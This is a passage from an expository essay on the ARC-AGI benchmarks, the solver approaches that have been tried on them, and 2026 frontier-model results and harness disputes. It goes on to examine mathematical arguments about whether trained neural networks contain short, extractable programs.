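If a language model is a store of memorised programs, as Chollet holds, it should fail on small variations of familiar problems. One of his examples from 2024 was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. According to Knoop and Chollet, models could decode shifts that are common in online examples but failed on unusual ones. Someone who understands the cipher treats the shift as a variable and can decode all 25 shifts equally well.

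ARC-AGI-1 makes every question unfamiliar in this way. No two puzzles have the same rule, so a solver cannot look up the answer to a new puzzle in a collection of solved ones. The organisers also keep some puzzles secret. Anyone can download the public sets. The organisers use the semi-private sets to test commercial models and reserve the private sets for contest entries that run without internet access. A high score on a public set is weaker evidence than the same score on a private one, because developers may have trained their systems on the public puzzles or adjusted their systems to them.

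Even though the private set is secret, developers can train their systems on similar puzzles that they generate themselves. Every rule is new, but the rules draw on a limited stock of ideas such as symmetry, counting and movement. If Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis is right, a network trained on enough variations may have seen all the pieces of a hidden puzzle, though never in that combination. So a score on the private set shows that a system can recombine pieces, but not how far it can go beyond its training.

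### Search programs and networks that train during the test

The earliest successful solvers used no learning. Their developers wrote a library of grid operations, such as rotating a grid, cropping it to its largest object or extending colours downwards. The solver tried single operations, then pairs and longer sequences, and kept those that reproduced all the demonstrations. Such a program would solve the puzzle above at once if its library included "extend colours downwards", but otherwise it might never find a short enough sequence.

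The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored 19% with this method. Chollet had predicted that program synthesis would win. He said in 2024 that refined versions had reached 36%, and that brute force could solve at least half of the puzzles. These results also exposed a flaw in ARC-AGI-1, because a solver could score respectably by trying enormous numbers of programs, which Chollet does not count as intelligence.

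The language model GPT-3 scored 0%, and by October 2024 OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached only 21% on the public leaderboard. Language models did better when they wrote programs to solve the puzzles. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle, ran them all, and kept those that reproduced the demonstrations. This method scored 43%. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time he multiplied the number of programs, so each further gain took more additional programs than the last. Knoop estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

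A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 contest with test-time training, a neural method that changes the network's weights for each puzzle. They scored 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1. The solver first makes practice questions out of the demonstrations. In the puzzle above, it could hide the second output grid and train the network to predict it from the first pair. It then rotates, reflects and recolours the grids to produce many more questions with the same underlying rule. After training briefly on these, the network predicts the answer to the real test grid. The solver restores the original weights before the next puzzle.

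The ARChitects' network predicted grids and did not write programs, which counts against Chollet's claim that solving new problems takes discrete program search. The result fits his narrower claim that a network with fixed weights does badly on new problems, because the method worked by changing the weights. But brute force could already solve about half of ARC-AGI-1, so the network's score of 53.5% was not yet strong evidence for either side.

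In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and scores fell. A team at the chipmaker NVIDIA won by training a small language model with 4 billion parameters on synthetic puzzles and then fine-tuning it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, gives the winning score as 24% on the private set, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle.

Another entry that year, CompressARC by Isaac Liao and colleagues, combines features of both camps. It trains a new network on each puzzle, with no earlier training or outside data, to find the most compressed description of that puzzle. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the contests, reports scores of about 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet wants symbolic descent to find short models of data, and CompressARC does something similar with ordinary neural training. But a compressed network is not yet a readable program, since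 nothing makes its numbers correspond to named variables.

### Writing a program or predicting the grid

In induction, a solver writes a program that fits the demonstrations and runs it on the test grid. In transduction, the solver predicts the output grid directly, without producing an explicit rule. Contest results cannot show which approach works better, because the entries also differ in size, training data and computing power.

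Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). They had language models write variations on a small collection of handwritten Python programs that solve ARC training puzzles, then ran the programs to generate many synthetic puzzles with known solutions. They trained two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter language model on these puzzles, one to write a program that solves each puzzle and the other to predict the output grid directly.

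The two models solved different puzzles, although their architecture and training puzzles were the same. The program writer was better at precise calculation and at combining several concepts, while the grid predictor was better at fuzzier, perceptual rules. The researchers could also test each program on the demonstrations and discard it if it failed. In the combined system, they used the grid predictor only when no program passed. With test-time training, this system scored 56.75% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, close to the 60.2% they give for the average person.

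This pattern is close to what you would expect from Chollet's two kinds of abstraction. It supports his view that discrete programs are a better way to express exact, composed rules. It doesn't support the further claim that neural networks cannot produce such programs, because a neural network trained in the usual way wrote these ones.

Two results from 2026 show how well specialised neural and symbolic solvers can do on the ARC puzzles. The company Cognizant trained a transformer with only 75 million parameters to predict grids cell by cell (*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, 2026). The model has a vocabulary of 14 tokens, ten for the colours and four for structure. Each token also carries the row and column of its cell and the number of its grid, so the model does not have to reconstruct the two-dimensional layout from a string. Training it to predict four tokens ahead instead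 of just one raised its score on ARC-AGI 1 from about 70% to 76%. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on a single graphics processor.

The 76% is for the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, so it is not comparable with the 53.5% on the private set. Cognizant also trained the model on the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles, though not on the test answers, which resembles test-time training on all the puzzles at once. To answer a puzzle, the model is given only one demonstration with the test grid. One demonstration often fits several rules, so the model probably relies on what it learned from the puzzle's other demonstrations during training. If so, its weights contain information about each puzzle's rule, but nobody has shown in what form.

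The system also has a symbolic part. It generates several candidate grids, then uses simple symbolic checks to remove those that break a pattern common to all the demonstrations, such as a fixed ratio between input and output grid sizes. On ARC-AGI-2, where puzzles combine several rules, the score dropped to about 17%, or 22% for eight models together. Li, Ellis and colleagues' comparison suggests that a grid predictor would show such a drop.

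AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public set of ARC-AGI-2, a little below Cognizant's single model. But AlexNot uses no neural network and costs only about $0.000035 per puzzle, thousands of times less than the 2025 winner. Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with the winning NVIDIA entry and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The NVIDIA entry had won with 24%, so the two systems seem to solve partly different puzzles, although the 31.53% and 24% scores may come from different puzzle sets.

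People supplied much of AlexNot's knowledge by building ideas such as objects and symmetry into its pattern-matchers, whereas Cognizant's model learned its patterns from examples. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of using symbols.

### Frontier models on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

General-purpose language models overtook the specialised entries before the end of 2025. In its year-end analysis, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and that a system from the company Poetiq, which repeatedly revised a commercial model's answers, scored 54%. These systems had far more computing power than the contest allowed. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared a few months later, ARC Prize (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26% on it.

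The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and run to November 2026.

| Listed in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | OpenAI GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Google Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
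| 17 November | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The ARC-AGI-3 figures can be compared only loosely, because ARC Prize uses two harnesses and the table does not show which one produced each score. A harness is the software that sends the model each frame of a game, passes on the model's chosen action and controls how much of the game's history the model can see.

OpenAI had complained about the original harness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders point out that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised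 old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize replied that a standard harness without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It later decided to report both kinds of score. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both, using semi-private games and six settings for how much the model reasons:

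| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

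Much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore comes from memory. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only what it writes down, so it has to predict what it will need later. Lost reasoning cannot explain the whole gap, though, because the Provider Adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. The adapter's handling of long conversations probably matters too.

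TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months, which is still a very large gain that the harness cannot explain.

Astra also learned the games quickly. On 96% of levels, Astra on the Provider Adapter at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in efficiency because its staff thought that even a successful AI would need to explore more. The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public with no special puzzle experience. ARC Prize's human score of 100% means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimates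 from the published logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

Counting actions measures how much experience of a new game a player needs, but not what the player learned beforehand, which Chollet's definition also counts. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar games, and it would then learn the test games in few actions. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside games.

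### Did o3 search for programs?

In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet said that neither ordinary language models nor o1 could beat ARC-AGI-1. Two months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public training set, but it could not have reached those scores on hidden puzzles by repeating answers it had seen.

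Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks. He thought that it searched during the test through many possible chains of thought, each describing in words the steps for solving the puzzle. Each chain would be a program written in natural language, and a learned evaluator probably guided the search towards promising ones. He stressed that this was speculation, since OpenAI had not published the method. He also noted that o3 had to evaluate its own written steps, whereas in the program synthesis he recommends, a computer can run Python code to check whether it reproduces the demonstrations.

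OpenAI researchers gave a simpler account. Nat McAleese described o1 as just a language model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and said o3 came from scaling up that training further. Many people concluded that more neural training had been enough and that ARC-AGI-1 had never required a symbolic component.

Both accounts could be true, because Chollet describes what o3 does during a test and McAleese describes how OpenAI made it. Reinforcement learning might teach a network to propose a rule, compare it with the demonstrations and try another if it doesn't fit, all in one stream of text. That would be a search over informal programs without a separate search component. The test settings partly support Chollet's account, since o3 made six attempts per puzzle in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the expensive one. But choosing among complete attempts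 is a much cruder search than the guided one he described.

Chollet's reading risks becoming impossible to refute if any text that lists steps counts as a program, because every reasoning model that succeeds would then confirm his theory. Testing the theory requires saying in advance which kinds of solver should fail.

The clearest evidence against Chollet would be a network with fixed weights that solves hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in a single attempt, without writing out steps or training on the demonstrations. Cognizant's model predicts grids directly, but it trains on the demonstrations and ranks several candidates. Chollet would also expect its weak score on ARC-AGI-2. Astra's 96.7% with no reasoning effort comes closer in one respect, since it suggests that long hidden deliberation is unnecessary. But Astra takes many turns in each game and can use the record of earlier ones, so it can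 still work step by step.

Models from commercial laboratories reached over 90% on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The results could also have counted against the view that scaling suffices, if larger language models had stalled while systems with an explicit program search kept improving. Knoop wrongly expected the solution to come from an outsider, "not a commercial lab training massive models". He also believed that 7 billion parameters and fewer than 10,000 lines of code could be enough. Chollet had predicted that the solution would build directly on combining deep learning with program search. Whether he was right depends on whether written reasoning counts as program search.

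Another test is how cost changes with accuracy. Knoop argued that brute-force search can be recognised because each further gain in accuracy takes a multiple of the computing power. Greenblatt's solver fit this pattern, but Astra's highest-scoring run on the Standard harness was also its cheapest. A model that works out the rules early needs fewer actions to finish, so its run costs less. Astra's costs make blind search an unlikely explanation for its success, but a well-guided search could produce the same pattern.

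Some solvers do write code. ARC Prize reports that the leading open-source entry at the first milestone of the 2026 contest, The Duck by Tufa Labs, uses a small language model that plays ARC-AGI-3 by writing and running Python. Astra did something similar in a separate test where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols, then a fourth to check these predictions against what happened on screen. This is close to the division of labour Chollet proposed, in which a network supplies the ideas and discrete programs make them exact. But the network came from ordinary large-scale training and wrote its programs in a language people had already invented.

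### Programs on the page and programs in the weights

ARC scores measure whether the final grid or the moves were right, so quite different processes can produce the same answer and get the same score. To solve the small puzzle above, one network might apply a learned general operation that finds the nearest coloured cell higher in the column and copies its colour. Another might use thousands of separate learned patterns for particular colours, positions and grid sizes. A third might write the Python function and have a computer run it.

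A single test grid may also fail to distinguish a general rule from a narrower one. If the test grid above had contained only the 2, the rule that copies the first coloured row would also have passed. The Python function would still be right on a grid of 300 by 300 cells, but ARC grids never exceed 30 by 30, so the score does not show whether a given solver would be.

People can read a program that a model writes, but the program is in the model's output, not its weights. While playing on the Standard harness, Astra developed a compact notation for its notes. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. ARC Prize describes such notes as a code-like symbolic model of the game. They show that the model can express its plans in symbols, but nobody has translated the billions of multiplications that turned the pixels into this note and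 selected this plan over others. The note is a new program for the game, whereas reverse compilation would extract a program from the network itself.

The notes may also leave out part of what guides the model. Researchers could check by changing "retract10 to2" to "retract10 to1" in the notes. If Astra then retracted the mechanism to length 1, they would know that it uses the note. If it still retracted it to length 2, its plan must have come from somewhere else, such as the game history or the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

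Finding a program inside the weights would take the same kind of experiment on the network's activations. Suppose a grid predictor solves the small puzzle, and researchers think a pattern in its activations stores the colour to spread down the first column. They could replace the pattern for 2 with the pattern for 4 and let the network finish. If the pattern works like a variable in a program, the new cells in that column should become 4 and the other columns should stay the same. The replacement should also work for other colours, columns and grid sizes. If it works only for a few familiar cases, the network has probably learned a patchwork of special cases, even if its ARC score is perfect.

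## Mathematical arguments about whether trained networks contain short programs

Researchers can test whether a network stores a colour as a variable by replacing a pattern in its activations, but they have to repeat the experiment for every network and every behaviour. Mathematical arguments are more general. Some give reasons to expect short programs in trained networks, and others to expect long programs or ones that nobody could find. Most of them use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which Chollet calls *H* in his formula for intelligence.

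### Deep learning as program synthesis

In January 2026, the researcher Zach Furman argued that deep learning works because it is a practical form of program synthesis. He thinks training searches for simple programs that explain the data and are built from reusable parts. Chollet wants to add program search to deep learning, but Furman thinks deep learning already does something similar. Furman says many researchers at leading laboratories hold this view informally but few defend it in public.

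Furman's ideal learner is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It considers every possible program, discards those that contradict the data so far, and gives each of the rest a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, where *L* is the program's length in bits. Suppose the data are 01010101. A 20-bit program that repeats "01" forever fits them, and so does a 30-bit program that prints these eight digits and then only zeros. The shorter program gets 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) times as much weight, so the method predicts that the pattern will continue. On any sequence, its total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on that predictor's complexity. But no computer can run the method exactly, and even approximations take exponential time.

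Furman defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. The limit matters because a single piece that took every input would be a lookup table. For example, a table recording whether each 100-bit string contains an odd number of ones needs 2<sup>100</sup> rows, but 99 exclusive-or steps, each with two inputs, compute the same answer. Every network is trivially a composition of neurons, so Furman's claim is about what the weights add. He compares the architecture to a chip of generic logic components, which an engineer can configure into many different circuits, and the trained weights to one configuration.

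His first argument concerns the size of networks. In 1989, DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved a lower bound on the number of parameters that a continuous method of approximation needs to handle every smooth function of *d* inputs with error *ε*:

*n* ≳ *ε*<sup>−*d*/*r*</sup>,

where *r* measures how smooth the functions are. If *ε* is 0.1 and *r* is 2, ten inputs require about 10<sup>5</sup> parameters, ignoring constants. A photograph with a million pixels would require about 10<sup>500,000</sup>. This explosion is known as the curse of dimensionality. Real networks classify photographs with millions of parameters, so the functions they learn must belong to some much smaller and more structured class.

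Furman thinks the structure is that of programs. A network can represent any Boolean circuit of polynomial size with only polynomially many neurons. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) computes "and", 1 − *x* computes "not", and every other logical operation is a combination of these two. A network can therefore copy a circuit gate by gate, with some extra neurons to carry earlier results forward. Furman also cites theorems about functions that deep networks can represent compactly but shallow ones cannot. These functions tend to be ones that a computer would calculate step by step, although he grants that many are too artificial to be much evidence about realistic tasks.

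These results, like the ReLU formula for carrying digits, do not show what networks learn in training. Structure other than composition could also make a task manageable. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that images and sounds share several statistical regularities, such as sparsity and similar patterns at different scales. A network might use these without learning anything that people would recognise as a procedure.

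### Evidence that training prefers simple functions

Furman's argument also works only if training favours simple solutions, because a large network can fit almost anything. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that an image classifier could memorise random labels for its training photographs almost perfectly, though it then failed on new photographs. The same network did well on new photographs when trained in the same way on the correct labels, so its capacity cannot explain the difference.

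*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied this preference in networks small enough to analyze almost completely. The networks took seven bits as input and returned one bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 answers, and there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, such functions. The researchers estimated a function's complexity from how well its string compresses. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 compresses well, but a string of coin tosses hardly compresses.

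They first set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which functions resulted. Simple functions were far more common than complex ones. The pattern fits a bound from earlier work,

*P*(*f*) ≲ 2<sup>−*aK*(*f*) + *b*</sup>,

where *P*(*f*) is the probability of getting function *f*, *K*(*f*) is its estimated complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants. The number of functions also grows exponentially with complexity, roughly as 2<sup>*K*</sup>. If *a* is 1, a function that is ten bits more complex is about a thousand times less likely, but there are about a thousand times as many functions like it. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Someone who picked functions at random from a complete list would almost always get a complex one.

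The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the others. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit all the training answers, and choosing among them at random did no better than chance on the test. The trained networks did much better when the target function was simple. To check that the simplicity bias was responsible, the researchers weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. The simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times more likely than the average function, but this no longer offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity. Networks with the weaker bias generalised much worse on simple targets. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly.

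The preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that training mostly preserves the bias that comes from random weights. To a first approximation, gradient descent arrives at each function as often as you would by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) suggests that the bias comes from the rule that turns a network's weights into a function. This rule is nonlinear, and it is short because the code for running a network takes little space. Many rules with these properties produce simple outputs far more often than complex ones. The explanation also requires that no complex function is highly probable, which the paper supports with experiments rather than a proof.

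This is good evidence that small networks are biased towards simple functions, but it doesn't show that programs can be extracted from them, because Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a network's answers, not of the computation that produces them. A short list of answers guarantees a short program with the same outputs, but the network may work differently, as the exclusive-or network did from `return x1 != x2`. Furman himself insists on this distinction. He would say that a network that has memorised every sum in a finite table and one that calculates the sums have learned different programs, even though they compute the same function.

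It is also unclear how far the result extends to large networks. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether deep learning minimises some precise kind of complexity, and if so, which kind. Candidates include Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size and the overall size of the weights. They add that researchers have characterised the bias precisely only in very specific settings.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems which took evolution millions of years to solve are unlikely to have trivial solutions. When a very simple system seems to solve one, it is probably using a superficial cue that happens to work on both the training and test data. A preference for simple functions could therefore lead a network to learn many short but wrong rules. A faithful program would have to include both those rules and the exceptions the network learned for cases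 where they fail, and the exceptions would make the program longer.

Furman also points out that networks trained by different people in different ways often have internal activations that match after a simple linear transformation. He takes this as a sign that training keeps finding members of a small family of good programs. Simon and colleagues review much of the same evidence and note that the similarity tends to grow with model size and performance. But they also cite 2026 work showing that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Even if networks do converge, they may be learning structure common to their data, which could be statistical and have no short symbolic form.

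### Programs in a continuous space

Furman admits that his hypothesis lacks a precise definition of what it means for a network to contain a program. Programs are discrete, so changing one symbol can change everything a program does, whereas a network's weights are continuous. Suppose one setting of the weights implements program A and another implements program B, which lacks one of A's subroutines. As you move smoothly from the first setting to the second, the network's behaviour also changes smoothly, and there is no obvious point where the subroutine disappears.

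He hopes singular learning theory will help. This mathematical theory, developed mainly by Sumio Watanabe, deals with models in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Furman's example is a dead neuron, which never activates. The network's output does not depend on that neuron's outgoing weights, so the network behaves like a smaller one without the neuron.

A model with two weights shows why this matters for simplicity. Let the model be *y* = *abx*, and suppose the correct output is always 0. The error is then proportional to (*ab*)<sup>2</sup>, so the model is perfect whenever either weight is 0. If both weights lie between 0 and 1, about 5.6% of all settings have (*ab*)<sup>2</sup> below 0.0001. If the error were instead *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup>, only *a* = *b* = 0 would be perfect, and about 0.008% of settings would have an error below 0.0001, about 700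 times fewer. A search that wanders through the space of weights is much more likely to find the first kind of solution.

The theory measures this with the learning coefficient, *λ*. As the permitted error *ε* shrinks, the share of settings that achieve it shrinks roughly as *ε*<sup>*λ*</sup>. An ordinary model with *d* parameters has *λ* = *d*/2, so the second model above has *λ* = 1. The first has *λ* = 1/2, as if it had only one parameter. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule and has seen *n* examples, Watanabe showed that the preferred region of weights is approximately the one that minimises

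*nL* + *λ* log *n*,

where *L* is the average loss in that region. The learner therefore accepts a slightly worse fit in exchange for a smaller *λ*, until it has enough data to justify the more complex solution.

Singular learning theory could thus explain how training comes to favour simple solutions even though the training objective doesn't include program length. It might also connect the continuous space of weights to the discrete structures inside it. But its classical results concern Bayesian learners, whereas networks train by gradient descent, which uses only the slope at the current weights. Furman speculates that simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones, so that gradient descent can build a program piece by piece, but he has no proof. Also, *λ* is a single number that can indicate that a solution is simple without identifying any of its variables or steps, so even with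 a complete theory of this kind, researchers would still have to extract the program.

### Is this only a new name for function fitting?

One commenter, who had done a doctorate in a program-synthesis laboratory, could not see what Furman's argument added. The commenter reasoned that programs are functions, so learning a program is a kind of curve fitting, and people in genetic programming have a saying to that effect. The commenter agreed that the structures inside some networks were interesting but did not see how they supported a larger thesis.

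Furman replied that the commenter had the claim backwards. A search for programs is, almost trivially, a search for functions. He claims that deep learning, which looks like generic function fitting, behaves like a search over programs that is biased toward simple ones. Most ways of fitting functions do not behave this way. In polynomial regression, for example, a person chooses a narrow family of curves in advance, whereas a deep network can represent essentially any function that a computer can calculate efficiently.

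The reply shows that the hypothesis has content. Chollet, who regards deep networks as fitted curves, would reject it. But the commenter's second reaction is a bigger problem for extracting programs from networks. After rereading the argument with Solomonoff induction in mind, the commenter asked what else neural networks could be doing, and expected them to resemble organisms or artificially evolved programs, with many modules but "a lot of crazy coupling and fragility". On this view, the programs would be fairly simple but not the simplest possible. Such programs are compatible with Furman's hypothesis but could be very unpleasant to read.

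A harder problem is how anyone could show that Furman is wrong. Few networks have been explained as clearly as the one that learned modular addition, and he concedes that current tools usually explain only a small part of a language model. In reply, he cites an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running Atari games. They could see which games stopped working when they disabled a single transistor, for instance, but these methods did not reveal how the chip worked. The chip was running programs, but the researchers were looking at the wrong level. Furman thinks that interpretability researchers may be in the same position, facing a program written for an unfamiliar "instruction set".

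The microprocessor analogy shows that a search can fail even when there is a program to find. It gives no reason to think that a trained network contains a program. Everyone already knew that the microprocessor ran programs, because people had designed the chip and written the games, but whether a trained network contains one is in dispute.

Used without restraint, the analogy would protect the hypothesis from any evidence, since every success would count in its favour and every failure would be blamed on the tools. A failed search should lower confidence in the hypothesis, and by more when the tools are better. Suppose you think a network is equally likely to contain a short program or not, and your tools would find an existing one 30% of the time. If they find nothing, your estimate should fall from 50% to about 41%. With tools that work 90% of the time, it should fall to about 9%. So researchers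 can test the hypothesis once they know how good their tools are, which they can measure on networks built to contain a known program. If a method reliably recovered planted programs of realistic size and complexity but kept finding nothing in trained networks, the microprocessor analogy would no longer be a good reason to dismiss the failures. Furman could still answer that training produces programs in a different style from those people write, but he would then have to describe the difference.

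Some of this vagueness is common to the whole field. Simon and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so two people can look at the same circuit and disagree about whether it confirms the hypothesis.

### A short method with a very long table

Even if training finds the shortest program that performs the task, that program may be enormous, because the world contains many facts that cannot be derived from one another. For example, no rule generates the birthdays of historical figures, so a program that outputs them has to store them in a table, and that table counts toward the program's description length.

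Two studies give rough estimates of how much a language model can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies made up of randomly generated facts, so they knew exactly how many bits of information the biographies contained. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which cannot be compressed, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

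For a model with a trillion parameters, 2 bits each make

10<sup>12</sup> × 2 = 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits = 250 gigabytes.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the total is 450 gigabytes. The weights take up 2,000 gigabytes if each is stored in 16 bits, so a 250-gigabyte program would be one-eighth the size of the network. It would still be about 200 times the size of the Linux kernel, assuming the kernel has 30 million lines of 40 characters each. Reading that much plain text nonstop at 250 words a minute would take more than 300 years.

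These figures are estimates of capacity, and a real model may store less because much of what it learns from ordinary text is repetitive and compressible. But however much interpretability improves, a program would need to contain the facts the model has stored in order to give the same answers.

How much this matters depends on what kind of information fills the space, which can't be determined from the 250-gigabyte figure. A table of capital cities is long but easy to read, and people check large databases by querying and sampling them. If a language model consisted of a little code and a huge table of such facts, researchers could study the code closely and treat the table as data. The prospects are worse if most of the space goes to things without names, such as billions of slight preferences for one phrase over another in particular contexts. Elhage and colleagues' tables of token pairs,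 with 2.5 billion entries each, are closer to that case.

### Why short programs are hard to find

No general method can find the shortest program that produces a given output. The length of that program is called the output's Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a program could calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of any string. You could then write a second program that uses it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. If the first program took a few thousand bits to write down, the second would be only slightly longer. Yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print. If the first program were longer, you could choose a larger number than a million. So no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string.

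This limit is not a serious obstacle to extraction, because nobody needs the very shortest program, and anyone who finds a reasonably short one can measure its length. It matters more for arguments that no short program exists. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent system of axioms, there is a fixed bound above which the system cannot prove that a particular string's complexity lies. The bound depends on the axioms. So nobody can expect a proof that every program with the same outputs as a very large network must be, say, hundreds of gigabytes long. The estimate in the previous section is convincing because random facts are overwhelmingly unlikely to have a short description, though nobody could prove it for a given model.

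Researchers usually look for the circuit behind one behaviour, which is a more modest aim than finding the shortest program. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how much computation this takes in multilayer perceptrons, ordinary networks without attention that are also a component of transformers. One task it covers is finding a sufficient circuit. Given a network, an input and a number *u*, the task is to determine whether a set of at most *u* neurons gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed.

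A network of 1,000 neurons has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sets of neurons, which is too many to check. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem, like many of its variants, is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, unless the very widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. The problem is still hard for shallow networks. Many of the variants also remain hard if you accept an approximate answer, such as a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or an answer that is correct with high probability. Some versions are even harder, particularly when the circuit has to match the network on all inputs and not just one.

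Some weaker versions of the problem are easy to solve. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it, but may also contain superfluous ones. Such a circuit must exist because the full network gives the right output and an empty one does not. If you remove neurons one at a time, some removal must be the first to break the behaviour, and the circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal. A researcher can use this circuit to predict the effect of an intervention, but it may be far larger than necessary.

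Hardness results of this type describe the worst case. Engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-hard problems because the instances that arise in practice have structure that makes them easier. Trained networks may have such structure too, and if Furman is right, they should. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because nobody yet knows what structure to assume. They also think it is consistent with existing experiments, in which current methods often give conflicting results and some circuits match a network on the inputs researchers tried but not on others. The paper also identifies hard problems that researchers could translate into well-studied ones, for which good practical methods exist.

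Even someone who could find the smallest circuit instantly would still have to work out what each neuron in it represents before they could turn it into a program. Someone who wants a readable program might prefer a larger circuit, because compact solutions often make each part do several jobs.

### Wolfram's lumps of irreducible computation

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the Mathematica software, doubts that trained networks usually contain anything readable. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he replaced neural networks with much simpler systems, including grids of black and white cells. Each cell takes its colour from its neighbours in the row above according to one of a few fixed rules. He randomly changed which rule each cell used and kept the changes that did not make the result worse. This training could produce, for example, a pattern that survived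 for a chosen number of steps and then died out.

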